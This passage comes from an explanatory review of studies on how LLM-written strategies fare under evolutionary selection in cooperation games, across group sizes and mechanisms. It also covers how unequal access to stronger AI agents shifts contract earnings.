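| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The results show no general improvement. Claude's aggressive strategies got better with self-criticism but worse in the disguised scenarios. GPT-5.4 Mini did worse than ChatGPT-4o in two of the three columns, though it is a scaled-down model and so not a directly comparable successor. The two studies also used different models to turn the strategies into code.

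A high ratio can also mean that a strategy is less aggressive, not better at exploiting its partners. After self-criticism, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than its cooperative ones. In all 18 combinations of model and request, an aggressive strategy earned less against cooperative strategies than another cooperative strategy did. So no model wrote aggressive strategies that, on average, could invade a large cooperative population.

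Mistakes weaken this protection. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies took over more often for all four newer models, whatever the form of the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies, for example, took over in 77% of noisy runs in the disguised scenarios when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive. Willis and colleagues suggest that random errors make it harder to recognize deliberate defection and therefore to know when to retaliate.

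Each of these populations contained strategies from only one model, so the results can't show whether a stronger model would displace a weaker one. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open what would happen if, for example, Gemini's strategies competed with GPT's.

### How much selfishness a group can absorb

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved from pairs to groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies under either selfish or collective instructions. The games were a public goods game, a simpler collective-risk game in which half the group must contribute, and a game with a common resource that shrinks if players take too much.

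How much selfish instruction a group could absorb depended on both the model and the game:

- In the **public goods game**, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish. Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed once the selfish share reached about 60%.
- In the **collective-risk game**, Claude's groups could still do well with about 60% selfish strategies, GPT's with 55% and Gemini's with 50%.
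- With the **common resource**, Gemini's groups of four did well in any mixture. In groups of 64, even wholly collective Gemini strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well among themselves at every size.

Gemini was thus the most tolerant model in one game and the least tolerant in another, which a single robustness score for each model would not show.

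The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy both the model and the instruction of someone who earned more. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Welfare | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
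| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish GPT strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game, but selfish Claude strategies had the largest share in the common resource game, at 38%.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Huynh and colleagues, in which a larger population favored the cooperator. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept the group at six, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the group but kept the population at 512. Small groups drawn from a large population differ by chance much more than groups of 64 do, so some small groups consist entirely of cooperators, whose high earnings attract imitators.

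The public goods game also returns less to each contributor as the group grows, from half a unit per unit contributed in a group of four to about 0.03 in a group of 64. Part of the collapse in that game may therefore come from the payoffs, not from how selection works in larger groups.

### Selection with a mechanism in place

Selection can also increase cooperation if the rules reward it. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to six agents. Selection for higher payoffs raised cooperation significantly in games with repetition, reputation, mediation or contracts, whereas pressure to maximize payoffs favors defection in the unmodified games.

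GPT-4o's results suggest one reason for the difference. This weak model earned the least both without a mechanism and under mediation and contracts, so selection would initially work against it in each case. Without a mechanism, users switching away from it would have hurt the other models by removing much of the remaining cooperation. Under mediation and contracts, the switch would have helped the other models, because the agents that earned more were mostly those that used the mechanism well.

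### Unequal access to agents

Willis and colleagues, citing the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Lewis Hammond and others, point out that developers routinely benchmark individual models, while the consequences of how those models behave collectively remain under-explored. In markets where agents differ in capability, for example, a person's agent can become less valuable simply because other people upgrade theirs.

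This effect can be estimated from the supply contracts that Liang and Xu studied. GPT-5 mini averaged $716 against its own copies and $621 against GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 averaged $767 against its own copies and $878 against GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5.2 earns more than GPT-5 mini against either model, so replicator dynamics predicts that it would spread through the whole population. The first user to switch from GPT-5 mini gains $162 per contract, but once everyone has switched, each user earns only $51 more than when everyone used GPT-5 mini. The last user still using GPT-5 mini earns $95 less than at the start, even though that user's agent hasn't changed.

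Fees could also turn the choice of agent into a social dilemma. If GPT-5.2 cost between $51 and $146 more per contract, each user would still gain by switching, but once everyone had switched, they would all be worse off than if nobody had. Actual fees are probably much too low for this, since even a simulated year of running a vending machine cost less than $500. In this example, the harm would therefore fall mainly on people who can't get the better agent.

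This example bears on the two proposals in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. A publicly available baseline agent would help most if it kept up with the agents others use, because a fixed baseline loses value as rivals upgrade. Credentials that let weaker agents deal only with each other would raise a GPT-5 mini user's earnings from $621 to $716 in this example. GPT-5.2 users would lose their weaker partners and earn $767 instead of $878, so they would have little reason to support the credentials.

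All of these projections assume that people can see which agents earn more and will switch to them. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of changing systems. If people don't notice how much a weak agent is losing them, as seemed to happen in Anthropic's office market, they may keep it for years, and the stronger agents that profit from it would still have partners to exploit.
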